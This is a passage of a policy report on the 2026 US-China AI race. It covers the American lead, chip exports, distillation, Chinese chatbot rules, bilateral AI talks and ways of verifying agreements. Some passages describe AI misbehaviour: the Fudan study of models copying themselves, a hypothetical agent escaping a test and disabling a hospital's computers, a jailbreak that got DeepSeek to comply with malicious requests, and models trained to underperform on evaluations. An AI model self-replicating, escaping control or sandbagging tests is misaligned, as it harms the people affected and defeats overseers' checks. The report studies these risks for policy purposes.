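Gallup asked a more balanced question in spring 2025, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded to help the United States compete in technology. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The result is more convincing because the sponsor wants the United States to win, but the question didn't mention China, and some people may have been thinking more about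 their personal data than about catastrophic risk.

Both polls predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have increased support for safety rules. Neither measured how much delay people would accept, and someone willing to wait a month for a safer model might refuse to wait three years.

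## How large is the American lead, and how much of it would rules cost?

The China argument holds only if the American lead is small enough to lose and safety rules would slow American developers significantly. Researchers measured the lead several times in 2026, but they have much less evidence on how much rules would slow developers. Some arithmetic still shows which kinds of rule could use up the lead.

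### How many months behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the lead by counting the months since the release of the American model that the best Chinese model matches. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

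Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a rough guide to the gap between the countries because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the simulations that Epoch runs to allow for uncertainty. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

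The gap also looks longer when measured by the difference in scores. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI gave 35 models tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, then estimated each model's ability from its results, taking into account how difficult the tasks were.

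DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results differ mainly because they come from different tests. CAISI included two tests whose questions aren't public, which makes it much harder for developers to train their models on the answers. On one, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI works for an administration that wants American AI to come out ahead, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

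British government testers reached similar conclusions to CAISI's about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

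AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate doesn't predict whether Chinese developers can match the unusually large jumps seen in April with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

By late July they had not. The two governments' testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

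| Measured by | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
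| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

According to Business Today (2026), however, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in scores can take a long time to make up. On Epoch's index, 8 points is only about 5% of the best model's score in May, yet it represents about seven months of progress. A legislator therefore can't use Stanford's percentage to judge how long the country could delay without losing its lead.

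The estimated gap in months also depends on the method, because a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Matching it with the better one understates the gap, and matching it with the worse one overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. Given these differences, four to eight months is a reasonable range for 2026.

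### Why the real gap may be different

All of these estimates rely mainly on models that companies have released or shown to testers. American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the estimates may understate the lead.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model on 1 July and releases it on 1 August. Judged by release dates, the American lead is four months, although the American company finished its model six months earlier. Release dates could also overstate the lead if a Chinese company or military laboratory kept its best model secret.

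A review before release would narrow only the gap between released models. The American company in the example would still have its model six months before its rival had one.

### What keeps American developers ahead?

Computing power is the biggest American advantage. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it harder for them to buy more computing power.

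If every fourfold increase in computing power were worth a year of progress, a 16-fold advantage would give American companies a two-year lead. Their actual lead is much smaller. One reason is that they use a lot of their computing power to serve customers instead of training models. Chinese developers must also be making up for their shortage of chips by using them efficiently and by learning from American models.

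The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which is more powerful than the chips previously allowed there but older than Nvidia's best ones. Lau and colleagues report that a House committee chairman released licensing records on 19 November 2026 showing that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

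Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to train V4 Pro. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s running at 40% of their top speed, they could do that much computing in about four days. Developers need far more computing power for experiments than for the final training run, but Alibaba could also run many more of those.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November and a week later blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping China get restricted chips.

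The rental curbs may already be having an effect. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests the gap could grow to about nine months if Chinese developers also find it harder to learn from American models.

Congress may go further in the annual defense bill. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The proposed Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder by requiring a way to confirm the location of exported chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the bill.

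### How Chinese developers learn from American models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities without its developer having to work out how to produce them. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers' terms generally forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing model.

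There is good evidence that Chinese developers have tried distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them deliberately.

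It is harder to tell how much distillation helps. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so badly in hacking. This is plausible because American developers block many advanced hacking requests, so a competitor can't easily collect the answers. But Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking.

Chinese developers can also read published research, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, and copy methods that American companies have already tested at great expense. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares all this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. The second figure is speculative because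 nobody has seen Chinese developers work without American models to learn from.

If the estimate is roughly right, China gains about seven months by following American developers. American companies could therefore gain more time by making their models harder to copy than they would lose from most of the proposed safety rules. To this end, Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October, and developers now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a competing model.

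### Does selling chips to China fit the argument?

David Sacks has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If so, the government should consider how much chip sales to China, as well as safety rules, could shorten that lead.

Suppose the extra chips let Chinese developers work 10% faster. In a year they would make the progress that used to take them 13.2 months, gaining 1.2 months on the United States. A safety law that slowed American developers by 10% would reduce the American lead by the same 1.2 months. An official who rejects the law because of China should therefore have a good reason before approving the chips.

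Supporters of chip sales argue that if Nvidia can't sell to China, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its own chips. Sales to China also help Nvidia pay for research. But Huawei can't yet make nearly enough advanced chips to meet Chinese demand, and the Chinese government wants to replace American chips whether or not Nvidia sells them. Chinese developers would probably use Nvidia's H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, at least for the next few years.

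The administration's position is therefore hard to defend by its own reasoning, because it approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China even though it cites China's progress as a reason not to regulate AI at home. The recent limits on chip rental fit its argument better. So does the position of Johnson, who opposes a moratorium on AI but wants tighter chip controls.

### What does compliance cost?

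California and New York do not appear to have published estimates of what their frontier AI laws cost developers. The closest official figure comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated that a company selling high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system for managing quality and compliance, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The study predates ChatGPT and covered products such as hiring software, so a frontier developer would probably pay much more.

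But even far higher compliance costs would barely affect the lead. Suppose audits, safety reports and extra staff cost a developer $50 million a year, more than 100 times the highest European estimate. If the developer spends $20 billion a year, that is 0.25% of its budget. If its progress slowed by the same proportion, it would lose less than one day of progress a year.

Studies of other industries show that regulation can discourage innovation, especially in small companies. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen examined French labor rules that apply to companies with 50 or more employees. Companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would bring them under the rules. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5%, mostly by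 discouraging small improvements rather than major breakthroughs.

The French study suggests that thresholds can discourage growth, so a developer with yearly revenue of $490 million might put off growing past California's $500 million threshold. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already far too large to avoid the law this way, and nearly all of the American lead depends on companies like them.

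Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have done more damage because it covers companies of almost every size. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect and the number of new apps fell by half. A rule that drives out half of new products is a serious burden, even though some of the lost apps may have been bad for users' privacy.

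Regulation doesn't always reduce research spending. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) that American industries spent more on research after the cost of complying with pollution rules rose. The industries didn't produce more patents, however, so the extra spending may have gone mainly into meeting the rules.

The AI industry itself also provides a little evidence. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate through the summer. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents would make the country lose its lead. It doesn't prove that the law had no effect on progress, since developers were also spending more and using AI to speed up their research.

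### Spending a four-month lead

Delay threatens the lead more than paperwork does. Suppose the American lead is four months, which is at the low end of the estimates. If an American company released a new model on 1 January 2027, a Chinese company would release an equally good one on 1 May.

Suppose a law requires a 30-day review before every release. The American model comes out on 31 January, so the lead in released models falls to three months. The company can train its next model during the review, so the next model also comes out only 30 days late. The lead stays at three months however many models the company releases.

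A law that slows research itself is different. If American developers make progress 10% more slowly, they complete 10.8 months' worth of work at their old pace each year, while Chinese developers complete 12. The lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and disappears after about three years and four months. The table shows the remaining lead in months, and includes a case in which China also slows down by 5% because it has less American progress to copy:

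| Years after the law takes effect | 30-day review | 10% slower, China unchanged | 10% slower, China 5% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | China leads by 0.8 | 1.6 |

A 30-day review thus shortens the lead almost as much in its first year as a 10% slowdown, but far less over four years. This counts in favor of the bills that give officials a fixed deadline. A review with no deadline, or one that stops the developer from training anything else, could shorten the lead much more. If a company releases three models a year and has to stop training for a month each time, it loses three months a year, and the four-month lead is gone in 16 months.

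A government review need not delay a release if it happens during the company's own tests. A company that already spends 30 days testing a finished model could let government testers work on it at the same time and still release it on 1 January. If its own tests take only 20 days, a 30-day review adds 10 days and leaves a lead of about 3.7 months. That delay is about as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause in training in September.

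The result also changes if Chinese developers depend on released American models. When the American release moves from 1 January to 31 January, a Chinese company that needs to study the model before matching it has to wait too. If the company depends on the model completely, it catches up on 31 May, and the lead is four months again. If half the delay carries over, the lead is three and a half months.

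ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to argue that holding models back for longer testing would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it. It expects limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research to shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing some of it sets a developer back less than one might expect. If computing power grows fourfold a year and determines all progress, a permanent 10% cut causes a one-time delay of just under a month. Cutting it by half causes a delay of six months, which is longer than the whole lead in the example.

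The assumption that Chinese developers would slow down along with American ones is fairly optimistic. They can still learn from older American models that they haven't fully copied, and they could find their own way forward if American progress slowed for long enough. But copying becomes less useful as they get closer, because they can't copy what nobody has built yet, so the last month of the gap may be harder to close than the first.

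Another weakness in the example is that it assumes steady progress. If AI systems do more and more of the research, a country that is four months ahead may soon pull further ahead, and an early delay could reduce its lead by more than the table suggests. This is the best reason to worry about a small slowdown. It applies to rules that restrict training or internal use, but hardly at all to rules that only delay public release, because a company can use a model for its own research while it waits.

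If American developers stopped and Chinese developers carried on at the same pace, an American lead of four or eight months would disappear in that same amount of time.

### How much lead is enough?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. He wants to make the lead as large as possible to give American developers more time for safety. Zilan Qian points out a problem with this plan in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, she asked how far would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

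Unless someone specifies how large a lead is enough, a politician can always say that the lead is still too small. An eight-month lead would last almost seven years if rules slowed American developers by 10%, but someone who wants a twelve-month lead first could still object to the rules.

Congress could deal with this by writing a threshold into the law. For example, it could require a 30-day review when CAISI finds that American models are at least three months ahead, and a 10-day review when the lead is smaller. The threshold would have to be well below most estimates of the lead, because if Congress chose six months, officials could lengthen or shorten the review just by changing which tests they used.

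## Would China hold back too?

How quickly American rules would use up the lead depends partly on whether Chinese developers face limits too. A Chinese company already needs government clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. David Sacks was therefore wrong in one respect when he thought it obvious in 2025 that China wouldn't burden its companies as Biden had burdened American ones. But Chinese officials designed the clearance system mainly to control what people read, and it does little to limit the training of dangerous models.

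### Getting a chatbot approved in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the country's internet, wrote most of China's binding rules on AI. The national legislature added to them when it amended the Cybersecurity Law.

| Rule | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
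| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Public chatbots and similar services need a security assessment and registration |
| Labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Top fines rise to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the state commits itself to monitoring AI risks |
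| Interim measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Providers of companion chatbots must protect users' wellbeing |

Before launching a chatbot in China, a company must test it under technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and 500 that the chatbot should answer, with a refusal rate of at most 5%. Without the last test, a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

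The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which runs its own tests and passes the application to Beijing. Under the measures, this is registration, but it works like a license because the company can't open the service until officials accept the application. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until the end of August. An employee of another Chinese developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and that the process took months.

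The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging national unity, discrimination, and violating copyright or privacy. None is a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone build a biological weapon. The rules on human-like services are also about users and social order. In the December 2025 draft, regulators wanted companies to remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide.

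The generative AI measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, use it internally and test its hacking ability without clearance. If a Chinese company had run the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the registration system would not have applied.

Even so, China's experience counts against the claim that any government check before release would make the United States lose the race. Chinese developers have stayed within about four to eight months of American ones under a system that can delay a public launch for months. They can keep training while they wait, as American developers could during a 30-day review. The comparison doesn't support stricter rules on training, because China doesn't have them.

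### What China does about catastrophic risk

Chinese leaders talk about the gravest dangers. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 added more on weapons and open-weight models. But the framework is guidance, with no penalties and no set level of ability at which a company must stop.

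In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behavior. Like the Accord, these commitments are voluntary.

The most detailed Chinese policy comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their July 2025 framework covers dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and self-replication. For each, it sets a yellow line, which serves as a warning, and a red line, which a model must not cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and found none over a red line, though most were over the yellow line for manipulating people. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result gives little assurance about current ones.

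Other Chinese researchers have published more alarming results. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models control of a computer that held the models' files and told each to make a working copy of itself. Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama in 50%. Copying files already on the same machine is much easier than escaping from a guarded data center, but the study shows that scientists in China can publish research on loss of control.

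Outside assessors have rated the Chinese companies poorly, and the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testers reported that, under a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test.

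China relies on self-regulation for catastrophic risk, much as the United States does, and its companies publish less about it than American companies do. China could tighten the rules quickly if its leaders became worried, because the Cyberspace Administration can issue binding measures without a vote in the legislature. So far the agency has used that power for other purposes.

### The talks of 2026

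American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments then agreed to start a regular dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

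Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit that week, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

The two announcements are almost identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like his new term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

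The more serious disagreement is about what the talks are for. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described them as a path toward global AI governance, in which China wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In July China launched its own international AI organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent has described the talks more narrowly, as a way to prepare for runaway agents and to stop cyber and biological weapons from spreading.

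Trump also described China's position differently from how Xi did. On the morning of 24 September, he posted about AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Two days later Trump ruled out closer cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 29 September, the day of the Accord, he again refused to govern AI jointly with Xi.

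Trump sounded different after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that super intelligence "may be too super" and that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails". Neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them has been announced, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but included no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

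The only specific result is Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments haven't explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how either side would check the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

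None of this restricts what either country may train or release. But it is now harder for Trump to argue that China would refuse every limit, because he has announced that Xi agreed to some.

### What an incident channel needs at home

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Shanghai and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Ohio. American officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The Chinese government could prevent that by quickly explaining the accident, but only if it knows about the escape.

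Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thinks an agent that enters computers in the other country without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would leave out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

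China has part of such a system. Since November 2025, organizations that run computer networks there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. The rule mainly covers damage to an organization's own network, so it may not cover an AI agent that attacks someone else's. The United States has no federal requirement that frontier developers report incidents. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act would help create one, and in this case the law would make cooperation with China easier rather than give China an advantage.

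A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel is operating.

Bessent also said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States would lose little by sharing a method of detecting whether a model can help make a weapon. But a test that shows how to bring out a model's hidden hacking ability could also help China use that ability, so officials would have to choose what to share.

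### How would each side check the other?

A warning channel needs little checking, because both countries benefit from using it honestly. A limit on training needs much more, because a country that secretly broke it could get ahead. To rely on such a limit, each government would need to be able to detect a violation early enough to respond, without either country having to give the other its best models.

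*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts verification methods by how much cooperation they need from the country being inspected. Satellites, intelligence and records of electricity use need no permission, inspections of data centers and chip factories require access, and other methods depend on features built into the chips.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat might defeat it |
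|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large new data centers | Spread the chips among ordinary buildings |
| Chip location checks | Whether a chip has left its permitted region | Use chips without the feature |
| Data-center inspection | How many chips are there and what they are doing | Keep an undeclared site |
| Shared evaluations | What a particular model can do | Submit a weaker model, or train it to underperform |

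Chip location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The proposed Chip Security Act would use location checks only against smuggling, not as part of an agreement. A location check doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it would cover Huawei's chips only if China agreed to build it into them.

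Inspectors could find out more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a small record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run, and inspectors would check that the records from a random sample of chips matched it. If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The difficulty is making sure the sample is drawn from all the chips in the country, including any in a secret data center.

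The danger of a secret data center would depend on its size. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a country hides 10,000 advanced chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of top speed. The chips would take about nine and a half months to reach the limit and would use roughly 14 megawatts, which is easy to disguise as the power use of an ordinary data center. With 100,000 chips, the country could reach the limit in 29 days, but it would have to hide more electricity use than that of 100,000 American homes. Verification is therefore more promising for the largest projects than for small ones. A fixed limit would also become less useful as training grows more efficient.

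Shared evaluations could begin sooner, because both countries already test models. American and British testers can download Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone. China can't download closed American models, so it would probably want access in return, and American companies would worry about distillation. Testers could reduce that risk by running an agreed set of questions on the developer's own machines and taking away only the scores.

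Arms control offers a precedent for verifying an agreement without full access. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and examined what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But missiles are large, and a government can copy a trained model onto a few disks. Inspectors would be much more successful at monitoring chips than at finding existing models.

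### Would China cheat?

History supports skeptics of an agreement. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in the world. In 2015 Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal the other country's trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, but by 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

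China could also gain from the talks themselves. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. If Washington relaxed the controls in return for a promise it couldn't check, Chinese developers would get what they lack most, computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he said September's modest results may already be near the most the relationship can bear.

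Cheating would also be easier for China, because it has no free press to expose a secret project, and an employee who reported one could go to prison. But Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust Washington. The United States left a missile defense treaty with Russia in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. A treaty on AI would need approval from two-thirds of the senators present, while a less formal deal might last only as long as Trump's presidency. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, suspects that Washington wants to manage the risks together while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent nearly confirmed this when he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

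Supporters of limited agreements reply that two governments don't need to trust each other much if neither gains by cheating. China has little to gain from letting a terrorist group use a Chinese model to make a virus, or from letting software start a nuclear war. Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries start with rules of this kind, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

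When a limit does slow development, the risk depends on how much each side gives up before it can detect cheating. If both countries agreed to slow research by 10%, but China secretly continued at full speed and American intelligence took six months to find out, the United States would lose about 0.6 months of its lead before it could return to full speed. Under a complete halt, it would lose six months to the same deception, which is more than its entire lead on the lower estimates. A halt would therefore need inspectors and chip monitoring that do not yet exist, while the two governments could try a small slowdown with their existing intelligence, provided it could detect cheating within months.
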